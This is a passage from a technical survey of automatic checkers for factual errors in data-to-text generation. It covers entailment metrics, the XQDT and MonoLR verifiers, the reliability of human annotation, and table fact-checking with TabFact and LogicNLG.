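These figures count each verdict only as accepted or faulty. On E2E, the script also classifies errors by type, and agreement across all four labels was 91.1% with the hand-written templates and 84.6% with the universal template.

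The precision and recall imply that about 53% of the WebNLG texts and about 35% of the E2E texts counted as faulty. Cohen's kappa is then about 0.55 for WebNLG and 0.85 for E2E. On WebNLG, the metric missed roughly 270 texts that the crowd had marked down and flagged roughly 230 that it had approved.

The confidence score had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the WebNLG ratings, between those of BLEU and METEOR. The number of facts in the source barely affected the metric's error rate on either dataset. Both datasets have short texts, though, and neither requires arithmetic over a table. The metric was still fairly competitive on this kind of data in 2026, when *XQDT* used it as a baseline and it found missing facts in E2E texts about as well as newly trained verifiers did.

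Dušek and Kasner attribute the better result on E2E to less varied wording and better templates. The standard also differs, since the 93.3% measures agreement with another program, which ignores any unsupported statement outside its slots, such as "with full service". When the metric correctly flagged such a phrase, this was counted as an error.

### The drop on human-written texts

A smaller test used expert labels, which are a better standard. Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser had supplied two sets from their work on cleaning E2E: 200 human-written texts from the training data and 400 texts by versions of TGen. Dušek and Kasner ran five checkers on both sets. They report rates, which correspond to these counts:

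| Checker | Human texts: faulty ones caught (of 80) | Human texts: good ones flagged (of 120) | TGen texts: faulty ones caught (of 38) | TGen texts: good ones flagged (of 362) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slug2Slug script | 44 | 11 | 38 | 0 |
| E2E slot script | 80 | 23 | 38 | 2 |
| TGen reranker | 78 | 111 | 38 | 289 |
| Entailment, hand-written templates | 50 | 30 | 36 | 7 |
| Entailment, universal template | 54 | 46 | 37 | 66 |

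On TGen's output, the entailment check with hand-written templates classified 97.8% of texts correctly, close to the E2E slot script's 99.5%. On human-written texts, its accuracy fell to 70% and its kappa fell from about 0.88 to 0.38. A checker that accepted every text would have scored 60% on this set, because 80 of the 200 texts were faulty.

The slot scripts also did worse on human-written texts, but the E2E script still caught every faulty one, while the entailment check missed 30. Most of these misses involve the value *restaurant*, which the E2E data and texts handle inconsistently. They probably occur because a description of a place serving Italian food seems to entail that the place is a restaurant, even when the data don't list that fact. Ignoring this value raises the entailment check's recall on the human-written texts to 97.6% and its accuracy to 76.5%, so nearly all the remaining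 mistakes must be false alarms.

The TGen reranker, a neural network trained on E2E's restaurant descriptions, was a far worse checker than an entailment model that had not been trained on any of them. TGen uses the reranker to choose among candidate texts, where a rough ranking may be enough. Training on in-domain data doesn't help much if the data are full of errors and the model has to get every fact right.

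The universal template did little harm on WebNLG, but it raised the number of false alarms on TGen's output from 7 to 66. Writing eight templates takes perhaps an hour, so it is worth doing for a small domain.

### Cheap restaurants and French people

Dušek and Kasner read 100 randomly chosen texts from each dataset on which the metric disagreed with the crowd workers or the script, to find out why. The paper's *Supplementary Material* sorts these disagreements by cause, and a text can have more than one cause or none.

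On E2E, 40 of the 100 disagreements involved the interpretation of a value. If the data gave a price of less than £20 and the text called the place "cheap", the metric reported an error. It also flagged a text that described The Punter as "adult only" where the data had *family-friendly: no*. The E2E dataset generally treats these phrases as equivalent, but the model couldn't have learned that convention from MultiNLI. A strict reader might even agree with the metric, since a restaurant can be unsuitable for children without banning them. Dušek and Kasner suggest fine-tuning the model on a little data from the domain.

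Poor templates contributed to 22 of the WebNLG disagreements. The template for *nationality* was "*subject* was *object*", which works for "French" but not for "United States". The data lists the comics writer René Goscinny's nationality as "French people", so the template produced "René Goscinny was French people". Another template turned a fact about the book *Aenir* into "One of the languages of Aenir is English language". The generated text read "aenir is written in english", which the metric classified as a hallucination, presumably because the template's sentence doesn't indicate that Aenir is something one can read. The templates the program extracted from WebNLG texts were apparently so uneven that they were hardly better than the universal one.

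Differing value formats caused seven more disagreements. For example, the data list the hero of Goscinny's comics as "Asterix (comicsCharacter)". A generated text used his usual name, Asterix, and the metric counted this as an omission.

The slot script and the crowd ratings also contained errors. In 33 of the E2E cases, the script had a missing or overly broad pattern. For example, it didn't match "for all the family" to family-friendly, which the metric handled correctly. The metric also flagged a text that called a restaurant "beautiful" and "reasonably liked", descriptions that no slot covers. The crowd workers gave a correct sentence about a university in Alba an average of 2.33, just below the cut-off, for no apparent reason. In 14 of the WebNLG cases, the text was clumsy or badly organised, which seems to be why the raters marked it down.

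### Reversed roles that passed

Many of the metric's mistakes so far are false alarms on correct texts. Huidrom, Dušek and colleagues (2022), in *Two Reproductions of a Human-Assessed Comparative Evaluation*, print a more worrying one, where it accepted a text that is plainly wrong. The source has two facts about a football club:

(FC Dinamo Batumi, manager, Levan Khomeriki)
(Aleksandre Guruli, club, FC Dinamo Batumi)

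The generator wrote "fc dinamo batumi was at levan khomeriki and manages aleksandre guruli", which says that the club belonged to its manager, Khomeriki, and manages its own player, Guruli. Crowdworkers rejected the text, but it passed all three entailment tests.

A likely explanation comes from research on NLI. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models trained on MultiNLI had learned to predict entailment whenever all the words of the hypothesis occur in the premise. They counted 2,158 training pairs in MultiNLI where this shortcut gives the right answer and only 261 where it doesn't, and 133 of those 261 contain a negation that a model could use to recognize them. So they built a test set, HANS, on which the shortcut fails. One type of pair swaps subject and object, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". A BERT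 model trained on MultiNLI got 0% of these swaps right.

Checking entailment in both directions gives little protection against reversed roles. A text that reverses roles uses much the same words as the facts, so a model that relies on word overlap will predict entailment whichever one is the premise.

Dušek and Kasner used a stronger model than BERT. Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021), in *Generalization in NLI*, trained several models on MultiNLI and tested them on HANS, where guessing gives 50%. The base version of BERT averaged 54% and RoBERTa-large about 80%. Entailment is the correct answer for half of the pairs in HANS, and models nearly always get those right. If that holds for RoBERTa-large, 80% overall means it still labelled about four in ten of the other pairs as entailment.

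However, HANS may exaggerate the problem. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) reports that models correctly classified 56.2% of the high-overlap false pairs in HANS, but 93.6% of such pairs in MultiNLI's development data. HANS relies on constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, such as the passive, so some of the failures may come from unfamiliar grammar rather than word overlap.

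The football sentence is also garbled, which may matter. Bhargava and colleagues inserted, deleted and swapped letters in sentence pairs that the base version of RoBERTa found difficult. Its accuracy rose by 12 to 20 points on entailment pairs and fell by 8 to 18 points on contradictions, so the garbled input made the model more likely to predict entailment. Nobody has tested which of these causes explains the football case. DataTuner's training rules don't produce examples with reversed roles either, so switching to its classifier might not fix the error.

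### Who was right in the disagreements

For each of the 200 disagreements, Dušek and Kasner also decided which side was right. On WebNLG they sided with the crowd in 51 cases and with the metric in 42. In the other 7 they thought both were wrong or couldn't decide. On E2E they sided with the script in 34 cases and with the metric in 45, and left 18 unresolved.

They concluded that the metric's accuracy is probably higher than measured. The metric disagreed with the crowd on 22.5% of the WebNLG texts, so if it was right in 42% of those cases, its accuracy would be about 87% instead of 77.5%. The same calculation raises its four-way accuracy on E2E from 91.1% to about 95%.

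These estimates are somewhat too favourable because the two judges reviewed only the texts on which the metric and the crowd disagreed, which can only raise the score. Some of the verdicts on which the metric and the crowd agreed must also be wrong. The judges had also designed the metric.

### The same analysis two years later

Huidrom and colleagues, who included Dušek and Kasner, repeated the analysis in 2022. The two original annotators and two new ones judged all 200 texts in a shuffled order. The team had to write instructions because none had been written in 2020.

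| Verdict | Original, 2020 | Same two annotators, 2022 | Two new annotators, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2E: metric right | 45 | 48 | 44 |
| E2E: script right | 34 | 36 | 41 |
| E2E: both wrong or unclear | 18 | 16 | 15 |
| WebNLG: metric right | 42 | 40 | 35 |
| WebNLG: crowd right | 51 | 38 | 59 |
| WebNLG: both wrong or unclear | 7 | 15 | 6 |

(Some columns add up to less than 100, apparently because verdicts are missing.)

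The E2E totals were largely reproduced, and the new annotators also favoured the metric, though by a smaller margin. There is little sign that the designers had been biased towards their own work. Huidrom and colleagues write that every repetition also confirmed the WebNLG finding of a slight advantage for the crowd, but this overstates the agreement, because the metric came out ahead by 40 to 38 when the original annotators repeated the task.

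Many verdicts on individual texts also differed from those given in 2020, which the totals don't show. On E2E, both the original and the new annotators matched the 2020 verdicts for 81% of the texts. On WebNLG, the new annotators matched them for 73% of the texts, but the original annotators did so for only 50%, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.14.

The 50% figure mixes changes of mind with differences between the two expert annotators, and both are concerning. The annotators divided the texts between them in 2020 and kept no record of who judged which. For the comparison, Huidrom and colleagues took a random half of the new verdicts from each annotator, so many texts pair one annotator's new verdict with the other's old one.

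The categories may also have confused annotators. One text in the reproduction reads "atlantic city, new jersey comes from the united states", followed by the correct capital. The crowd had rejected this text and the metric had accepted it, so one of them had to be right, but the annotator labelled it "both incorrect".

Agreement on the causes was lower still. The E2E annotators consistently named price ranges as the most common cause (30 cases in 2020, then 33 and 28), so the problem with "cheap" is well supported. On WebNLG, cases blamed on templates fell from 22 to 16 with the original annotators and to 5 with the new ones. One new annotator blamed value formats 26 times and the other never did. The examples of bad templates are real, but the evidence doesn't establish how much of the metric's error bad templates explain.

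### Human ratings as the standard

Many of the correlations in this field are measured against the WebNLG ratings, but when experts reviewed the disputed cases, they found a large share of those ratings wrong. Each rating is an average over several crowd workers, and a threshold of 2.5 separates "correct" from "faulty", so small differences in taste, some of them about grammar, can change a text's label.

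Errors in the crowd's ratings affect averages over many texts less than verdicts on single texts. With the 2022 totals in place of the original ones, the metric's estimated accuracy on WebNLG is still between 85% and 87%. But the ratings aren't reliable enough to rank checkers whose scores are close. The two kinds of template differed by 0.7 points on WebNLG, or about 16 texts, while by Dušek and Kasner's count the crowd was wrong about some 200 of the disputed texts. Because the crowd penalised bad grammar, a checker could even score higher by learning to do the same.

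Labels for added content are especially unreliable. *XQDT* reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.104 for this label among the annotators of one set of E2E texts. Like kappa, alpha measures agreement beyond chance, so labels with a value this low are of little use for telling a good detector of unsupported statements from a bad one.

Results from other human evaluations also vary when the evaluations are repeated. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, collected repeated experiments and measured this variation as the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean, corrected for small samples. They call values up to about 10 good and values above about 30 poor. In one study, more than 130 people counted the facts in generated texts. Across the original count and two repeats by other groups, the average number of supported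 facts had a variation of 12, but the number of contradicted facts, which a fidelity check is supposed to find, had a variation of 85. Part of that gap may exist because a small average inflates the percentage.

In another of these experiments, two evaluators checked scientific definitions written by three systems for factual errors. The original pair agreed on an error in 16%, 33% and 67% of the systems' definitions, respectively. When a new pair repeated the task, the figures were 57%, 51% and 54%, so nearly all the difference between the systems disappeared. Belz and colleagues found that experiments tend to be easier to reproduce when they use more evaluators and harder to reproduce when the judgements are more demanding.

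Written instructions for evaluators would help too. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 recent papers that used people to evaluate longer generated texts, and only about half included the evaluators' guidelines. Without the guidelines, a reader can't tell whether evaluators counted "cheap" as an error when the data gave a price of less than £20, and a checker's score may depend on that.

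## Verifiers that name the wrong, missing or added fact

Suppose a checker gives the label "omission and hallucination" to a text written from seven facts. To correct the text, a person still has to compare every fact with every phrase, which is nearly as much work as checking it without help. A text with one wrong date and one missing fact would get the same label as a text that is wrong throughout.

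Some of the earlier checks help locate errors, but the entailment check by Dušek and Kasner can name only the missing facts, and FactSpotter does not check anything the text adds. *XQDT* (Efimov-Zhang, Song and Gardent, 2026) lists both the source facts that the text omits or gets wrong and the facts in the text that the source lacks.

### Four labels and two scores

XQDT's verifier is a language model that Efimov-Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned to read a set of triples and a text and to write out labelled triples. An encoder with a fixed set of labels can't output a fact that is missing from the source, but a language model can write one. There are four labels:

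- *Correct*: the text expresses the source triple accurately and completely.
- *Incorrect*: the text expresses the triple with one element wrong, or with subject and object reversed.
- *Omitted*: the text doesn't express the triple, or gets at least two of its three elements wrong.
- *Extra*: the text expresses a fact that has no counterpart in the source.

The boundary between incorrect and omitted triples is a convention. If the source says that Confucius was born in Shandong and the text says Korea, the triple counts as incorrect. If the source says that Paris is the capital of France and the text says "Berlin is the capital of Germany", the triple counts as omitted, because both the subject and the object have changed.

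A program then counts the labels and computes two scores for the text:

precision = correct / (correct + incorrect + extra)

recall = correct / (correct + incorrect + omitted)

In this section, precision is the share of the text's facts that are right, and recall is the share of the source's facts that the text gets right. Earlier sections used the same words to describe the quality of a checker. An incorrect fact lowers both scores, an extra fact lowers only precision, and an omission lowers only recall.

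The paper's example has five facts about Marie Curie. The text says she was born in Krakow in 1867, moved to Paris, researched radioactivity and discovered radium with her husband, Pierre Curie.

| Fact | Label |
|---|---|
| (Marie Curie, discovered, radium) | Correct |
| (Marie Curie, birth year, 1867) | Correct |
| (Marie Curie, field, radioactivity) | Correct |
| (Marie Curie, birth place, Warsaw) | Incorrect: the text has Krakow |
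| (Marie Curie, death year, 1934) | Omitted |
| (Marie Curie, moved to, Paris) | Extra |
| (Marie Curie, husband, Pierre Curie) | Extra |

Precision is 3/(3 + 1 + 2) = 0.50, recall is 3/(3 + 1 + 1) = 0.60, and their harmonic mean is 0.55. Both extra facts are true of Marie Curie, but they lower the score because the source doesn't contain them.

Correct labels for the Blue Spice sentences would give these scores:

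| Text | Labels | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Spice is a pub in the riverside area | 2 correct | 1 | 1 |
| Blue Spice is in the riverside area | 1 correct, 1 omitted | 1 | 0.5 |
| Blue Spice is a pub in the city centre | 1 correct, 1 incorrect | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Blue Spice is a family-friendly pub in the riverside area | 2 correct, 1 extra | 0.67 | 1 |

The city-centre sentence now has one error with its own label, where the entailment check reported both an omission and a hallucination.

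### Changing the data instead of the text

The verifier learns from synthetic errors, as DataTuner's classifier did, but the program makes most of them by altering the data and leaving the human-written text alone. With "Blue Spice is a pub in the riverside area" as the text, it could make these changes:

| Change to the data | Label to learn |
|---|---|
| Remove (Blue Spice, area, riverside) | Extra: (Blue Spice, area, riverside) |
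| Add (Blue Spice, food, Italian) | Omitted: (Blue Spice, food, Italian) |
| Replace *riverside* with *city centre* | Incorrect: (Blue Spice, area, city centre) |
| Reverse the triple to (riverside, area, Blue Spice) | Incorrect: (riverside, area, Blue Spice) |

This method produces several kinds of error that DataTuner's rules could not. Removing one triple can leave a single word unsupported, and a wrong value can come from outside the source. The training data also include examples with reversed roles. One example can contain several errors, as real texts do, and about 45% of the 28,249 faulty training examples from WebNLG contain more than one type.

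The program keeps its changes close to the original data because an error about an unrelated topic would be too easy to spot. It adds facts only from sources that share an entity or a predicate with the original. It adds at most four and rejects any that match an original fact in two or more elements. To replace a name, it looks for entities that occur with the same predicate, discards near-synonyms by comparing their vectors, and chooses from the 30 closest that remain. It doesn't reverse triples whose predicate works in both directions, such as *sibling*. Finally, it shuffles the sentences and the triples so that their order provides no clues.

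Efimov-Zhang and colleagues checked 180 of the synthetic examples by hand. In 169 of them (94%), the intended error was real and had the right label. Only 154 (86%) had no other errors, so about one example in seven trains the verifier to overlook an error.

A model can also detect some of these errors from the altered data alone. In one of the paper's examples, the program reversed a fact about a restaurant's price range, producing (high, price range, Wildwood). In another, it added a fact about a restaurant called Strada to data about one called Clowns. Real generators make their mistakes in the text and leave the data unaltered, so scores on these synthetic errors are probably somewhat too high.

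### Results on synthetic errors

Efimov-Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models of various sizes from the open-weight Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. They compared these verifiers with general models prompted with error definitions and a few examples. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 did best among the prompted models. The table gives the F1 scores of two verifiers and GPT-5.1 for each type of error in the WebNLG test data. Each verifier's name includes its size in billions of parameters.

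| Checker | Omitted | Incorrect | Extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B verifier | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-0.6B verifier | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.1, prompted | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| *With looser matching:* | | | |
| Qwen3-8B verifier | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5.1, prompted | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

In the first three rows, an answer counts as correct only if the subject, predicate and object all match the label exactly. The looser score compares the vectors of the triples and gives partial credit for similar meanings.

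The verifiers have an advantage on this test because the program that generated it also generated their training data. For extra content, exact matching also penalizes differences in wording. A model that reports (Blue Spice, location, riverside) has found the right phrase but gets no credit if the label uses *area* instead of *location*. GPT-5.1's F1 for extra content rises from 0.18 to 0.73 with looser matching, so most of its apparent failure came from differences in wording. The looser score may be too generous, since even a poor match earns some credit.

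Efimov-Zhang and colleagues found the same effect in a verifier, Qwen3-8B, which they trained only on WebNLG and tested on restaurant descriptions from E2E. Its F1 for omitted and incorrect facts was still above 0.90. For extra facts, F1 was 0.28 with exact matching but 0.81 with looser matching. The gap often arose because the verifier had found the right content but written it in the style of WebNLG. When the training data included E2E, the exact-match F1 for extra facts was 0.98.

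### Why added content is harder to find

A verifier can find omissions by checking whether the text expresses each triple in the source, and it can report a missing fact by copying the triple. Added facts aren't in the source, so the verifier has to find a phrase in the text that matches nothing there, identify the facts the phrase expresses, and choose a name for each relation.

Splitting text into facts involves some judgement even when nobody disputes the meaning. The Marie Curie text says she discovered radium with her husband, Pierre Curie. The paper counts one extra fact here, that Pierre was her husband. But the text also says Pierre discovered radium, and counting that too would lower precision from 0.50 to 0.43.

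*MedHal-Loc* (2026), a benchmark for locating errors in medical text, includes a detector that extracts triples and looks for the faulty ones. It cannot locate an error in a phrase it did not turn into a triple. For example, it extracted no triple for some wrong names or for an invented clause about waiting times. For errors about mechanisms, its triples covered 79% of the errors, and it located them 6.8 percentage points more often than chance. For errors about relations, coverage was 44% and the gain was 1.9 points. None of the gains was statistically significant, so the link between coverage and success is suggestive at best.

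### MonoLR: scores without a list of errors

A researcher who only wants to compare generators may not need a list of errors. *Semantic Evaluation of Multilingual Knowledge Graph-to-Text Generation via NLI Fine-Tuning* (Martinez, Parmentier and Gardent, 2025) describes MonoLR, which estimates precision and recall directly.

Martinez and colleagues build MonoLR from a multilingual NLI model. They use only its entailment output and train it to predict a number between 0 and 1. When the data is the premise and the text is the hypothesis, this number measures how much of the text follows from the data, which is precision. Swapping the two inputs gives recall. Computing both scores takes two runs of a small model, while XQDT writes its report token by token and takes longer when there are more errors to list.

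The training data again come from changing the source and keeping the text. The sentence "Alice is an American writer" expresses two facts. If the source contains only her occupation, it supports one of the two, so precision is 0.5. Recall is 1 because the text expresses everything in the source. If the source lists her occupation but gives her country as Mexico, both scores are 0.5. Martinez and colleagues made about 1.8 million examples in six languages, using machine translation for the languages other than English.

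MonoLR's scores can be far off, and without a list of errors a user can't see why. In one case the source gives the metropolitan population of Ciudad Ayala, and the generated text reads "1777539 is the population metro in the country". Human annotators gave the text an average precision of 0.12, but MonoLR gave it 0.88. However, MonoLR also works in languages such as Welsh and Maltese, while XQDT has been tested only in English.

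To test MonoLR, Martinez and colleagues created 4L-RP-Human, a set of human ratings for precision and recall in four languages, with 50 data-text pairs per language. Annotators answered questions such as "How many Triples from the text can you find in the Table?" on a five-point scale from "none" to "all". The four English annotators agreed moderately (Fleiss' kappa of 0.47). The researchers chose the pairs so that MonoLR's scores covered the whole range. Correlations on such a set tend to be higher than on ordinary output, where most texts are good and the scores lie close together.

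The human ratings also contain mistakes. One Russian text correctly states that 11 Diagonal Street is in South Africa, the only fact in its source. MonoLR gave it full marks, but the annotators gave it an average of 0.12 for both precision and recall.

### Agreement with human ratings

Efimov-Zhang and colleagues compared the checkers with 4L-RP-Human, apparently using only the English pairs, and with ratings from two WebNLG competitions. These are the Spearman correlations of each checker's F1 score with the ratings of single texts:

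| Checker | 4L-RP-Human | WebNLG 2020 | WebNLG 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B verifier | 0.896 | 0.632 | 0.825 |
| Qwen3-14B verifier | 0.695 | 0.637 | 0.767 |
| GPT-5.1, prompted | 0.785 | 0.624 | Not reported |
| Entailment check from 2020 | 0.733 | 0.632 | 0.785 |
| MonoLR | 0.706 | 0.651 | 0.814 |

The Qwen3-8B verifier has a clear lead on 4L-RP-Human, but the test has only about 50 pairs and the 95% confidence intervals overlap, at roughly 0.82 to 0.94 for the verifier and 0.65 to 0.87 for GPT-5.1. The researchers also tested a dozen verifiers, and the best of a dozen tends to look better on a small test than it really is. For recall alone, FactSpotter reached 0.865, close to the verifier's 0.889, so most of what XQDT adds over FactSpotter on this test is the ability to score precision.

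On WebNLG 2020, the Qwen3-8B verifier no longer leads the entailment check but has the same correlation, and the best verifier of any size reached only 0.653. One likely reason is that the competition's raters disagreed with each other. Another is that the raters for 4L-RP-Human judged what share of the facts is right, which is exactly what XQDT calculates, while for WebNLG 2020 the researchers had to construct a comparable score by multiplying a correctness rating by a relevance rating and combining the result with a coverage rating.

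When scores are averaged for each system, the method that agrees better with the human ranking depends on the dataset. On WebNLG 2020, the Qwen3-8B verifier had a correlation of 0.86 with the human ranking, compared with 0.81 for the entailment check. On WebNLG 2017, the entailment check was ahead, 0.95 to 0.85, although that comparison covers only nine systems.

The larger Qwen3-14B verifier did slightly better than Qwen3-8B on synthetic errors, with an average F1 of 0.917 against 0.909, but much worse on 4L-RP-Human. On WebNLG 2017, its correlation was even lower than BLEU's 0.796. Gemma 3 shows a similar drop on 4L-RP-Human, from 0.874 for the 4B model to 0.627 for the 12B model. Efimov-Zhang and colleagues suggest that the larger models learned patterns specific to the synthetic errors. A poor training run could also be responsible, since they report only one verifier of each size. Either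 way, a developer can't choose the best verifier by its score on synthetic errors.

### Missing and added facts in E2E

The human ratings from the E2E competition include three labels for each text: correct, missing information and added information. To compare XQDT with them, the researchers counted incorrect facts as missing and extra facts as added. The table gives the F1 for each label:

| Checker | Correct | Missing | Added |
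|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment check from 2020 | 0.894 | 0.775 | 0.318 |
| Qwen3-8B verifier | 0.894 | 0.757 | 0.233 |
| Best verifier for each label | 0.894 | 0.760 | 0.241 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted | 0.616 | 0.492 | 0.090 |

The six-year-old entailment check performs as well as the new verifiers on correct texts and better on the other two labels. Efimov-Zhang and colleagues point out that its hand-written templates suit E2E's narrow domain. The three-label comparison also doesn't measure XQDT's ability to identify which fact is wrong.

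No checker did well on added information. Llama 3.3 caught 80% of the texts that people had labelled this way, but fewer than 5% of the texts it flagged had the label. Another prompted model's scores imply that at most 4% of the texts have the label, so even a few false alarms per hundred good texts greatly reduce precision.

The human labels are weak evidence as well. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.369 for missing information and, as noted, 0.104 for additions. The crowd workers also scored the texts for quality, and Efimov-Zhang and colleagues found that 12 of them had given every text the same score. The low figures for added information therefore don't show how well XQDT finds it, and the entailment check's lead on that label may not mean much.

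### Errors in an automatically written corpus

KELM is a collection of about 18 million texts that a T5 model generated from Wikidata triples. Nobody has checked most of them, so a program that could find the faulty ones would help anyone who trains models on the collection.

Efimov-Zhang and colleagues chose 60 data-text pairs with one to six triples each and ran four Qwen3 verifiers on them. Three annotators, all from the research team, judged every error that the verifiers reported and added any that they had missed. Precision and recall here measure the checkers again:

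| Checker | Precision | Recall | F1 | 95% interval for F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B verifier | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.59–0.78 |
| GPT-5.1, prompted | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.59–0.77 |
| Qwen3-4B verifier | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.47–0.68 |
| Qwen3-14B verifier | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.36–0.58 |

The 8B verifier and GPT-5.1 nearly tie. GPT-5.1 finds more of the errors, while the verifier raises fewer false alarms. The annotation procedure may favour the verifiers, because the annotators started from the verifiers' reports. They could more easily overlook an error that only GPT-5.1 had noticed, which would then count as a false alarm by GPT-5.1.

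The verifier's F1 of 0.69 is much lower than its 0.91 on synthetic errors. False alarms made up 74% of its mistakes. For example, it flagged "Rosewood is located in the Division of Farrer, New South Wales" as incorrect, apparently because the predicate in the data was the much longer "located in the administrative territorial entity". WebNLG texts usually stay close to the wording of their triples, so a verifier trained on them may treat looser wording as an error.

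The verifiers also missed some differences in meaning. One text described the writer Max Frisch as a nominee for the Heinrich Heine Prize, but according to the data he received it. The report for this text listed no error.

On KELM, the 8B verifier did best on added content, with an F1 of 0.70, compared with 0.60 for missing facts and 0.59 for incorrect ones. The annotators marked additions by copying phrases from the text, so they didn't have to choose a relation name. With only 60 pairs, the order of the three types could be due to chance, but the result is a reason to doubt that additions are always the hardest errors to find.

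### Using the error list to repair a text

A language model can use a list of wrong facts to revise a text. Efimov-Zhang and colleagues gave the Qwen3-8B verifier's report to a second model, along with the source and the text, and repeated the process up to three times. They prompted the second model to check the report against the source, since the verifier may be wrong.

According to the source data in one example, the album *Squeeze* came before *Bootleg Series Volume 1: The Quine Tapes*. The generated text reverses the order and leaves out the genre. In the first round, the verifier reported only the missing genre, and the second model added it. In the second round, the verifier reported the reversed order, which was the more serious error, and the second model corrected it, leaving no errors in the text.

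The researchers tested these repairs on WebNLG texts by Control Prefix, a fine-tuned generator that already did well on this dataset. They compared the verifier's report with the second model's own criticism of the text. These are the scores after three rounds:

| Second model and source of feedback | BLEU | METEOR | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | 53.81 | 41.58 | 95.72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, own criticism | 47.26 | 39.72 | 95.09 |
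| Llama 3.1 8B, verifier's report | 53.88 | 41.86 | 95.75 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, own criticism | 54.21 | 42.20 | 95.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, verifier's report | 53.98 | 41.91 | 95.75 |

The gains with the verifier's report were all tiny. The small Llama model moved the texts much further from the references when it relied on its own criticism, and the report prevented this. The larger model scored slightly higher without the report.

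All three metrics barely change when a single fact changes, and nobody counted the factual errors before and after the repairs. The scores therefore don't show whether the repaired texts are more accurate. They also don't show whether the larger model's own criticism corrected more facts than the verifier's report did or only brought the wording closer to the references.

Repairs worked better in the opposite task, extracting triples from text. The F1 score for exactly correct triples rose by up to 6.6 points on WebNLG and 9.9 points on GenWiki, a noisier dataset. In extraction, the verifier's report identifies the triple to delete, add or change. To repair prose, a model has to find the phrase that expresses the fact and reword it without damaging the rest of the sentence, and a false alarm can make it rewrite a correct phrase.

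## Tables, arithmetic and long reports

Checks that compare individual facts work best when each statement in the text matches one fact in the source. A sentence about a table may instead follow from several cells together. Suppose a basketball game has these scores by quarter:

| Team | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawks | 28 | 24 | 21 | 30 | 103 |
| Kings | 25 | 30 | 27 | 19 | 101 |

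"The Kings led 55–52 at half-time" is true, because over the first two quarters the Kings scored 25 + 30 = 55 points and the Hawks scored 28 + 24 = 52. The Hawks led 28–25 after the first quarter, so "The Hawks led 28–25 at half-time" is false.

A rule that checks whether each number in a sentence appears in the table gets both sentences wrong. It rejects the true one because no cell contains 55 or 52, and accepts the false one because 28 and 25 are both in the table.

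Templates and an entailment model may do no better. The templates produce facts such as "The Hawks scored 28 points in the first quarter". The model then has to treat a half as two quarters, pick out the right four numbers, add them in pairs and compare the sums. The false sentence shares its numbers with the facts, so a model that relies on word overlap would score it above the true one. The omission check also fails because the quarter scores can't be worked out from the half-time score, so it would report all of them as missing.

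Some words take even more data to check. A program has to read every row to check "most" or "only", and it needs the result of another game to check "their second win in a row".

### TabFact: reading the table or running a program

*TabFact* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) contains 118,275 statements about 16,573 Wikipedia tables, each labelled as entailed or refuted. Crowd workers wrote the true statements first. The simple ones restate a single row, while the complex ones combine several, often by counting or finding the highest value. Workers then made false statements by rewriting true ones in the same style and at about the same length, and weren't allowed just to add "not". A BERT classifier that saw only the statements was right 50.5% of the time, so the wording alone is almost no help in telling true statements from false ones.

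TabFact has no neutral label because annotators tended to confuse it with "refuted", so a classifier trained on this dataset can't distinguish unsupported statements from contradicted ones.

The researchers built two checkers. One, Table-BERT, writes the table out as text and gives it to BERT together with the statement. Its accuracy was 50.4%, no better than guessing, when only markers separated the cells, and 65.1% when the cells were written as rough sentences, such as "row one's game is 51; the date is February".

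The other checker searches for a program that expresses the statement. It has about 50 functions, such as count, average and filter, and uses words like "more" in the statement to choose which ones to try. For the half-time claim, a suitable program would add up each team's first two quarters and compare the sums. The search usually finds many candidates, so a trained network ranks them, and the top-ranked program's result is the verdict.

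| Checker | Simple statements | Complex statements | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table-BERT | 79.1% | 58.2% | 65.1% |
| Program search | 78.7% | 58.5% | 65.3% |

People scored 92.1% on a sample of about 2,000 statements, on which both checkers scored below 70%.

A program is easier to inspect than a probability, but the programs here were often wrong. In 100 statements that the researchers examined, the checker linked names and values to the table correctly 58% of the time. The search found a correct program in 51% of those cases, or about 30% of all statements. If the checker got all of those right and guessed on the other 70%, its accuracy would be 30% + 35% = 65%, almost exactly what it scored.

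### LogicNLG's two automatic checks

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Logical Natural Language Generation from Open-Domain Tables*, turned about 37,000 of TabFact's complex true statements into LogicNLG, a dataset for training generators. They then needed a way to check the generators' output.

Extracting relations doesn't work well for sentences that require arithmetic. In one medal table, Canada has three gold medals and Mexico two, and Colombia has one gold, three silver and no bronze. "Canada obtained 1 more gold medal than Mexico" doesn't fit into a triple. "Colombia has 4 medals in total" gives (Colombia, medal, 4), which matches no cell, so the check rejects a true sentence.

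The two new checks follow the same approaches as the TabFact checkers:

- NLI-Acc is the share of generated sentences to which Table-BERT gives an entailment probability above 0.5.
- SP-Acc is the share for which a semantic parser, which translates sentences into programs, finds a top-ranked program that returns "true" when run on the table.

To test the checks, crowd workers wrote a false version of each true sentence by changing as few words as possible, for example "more" to "less". On these pairs, the parser was right 60% of the time and the entailment check 65%, compared with 50% for guessing.

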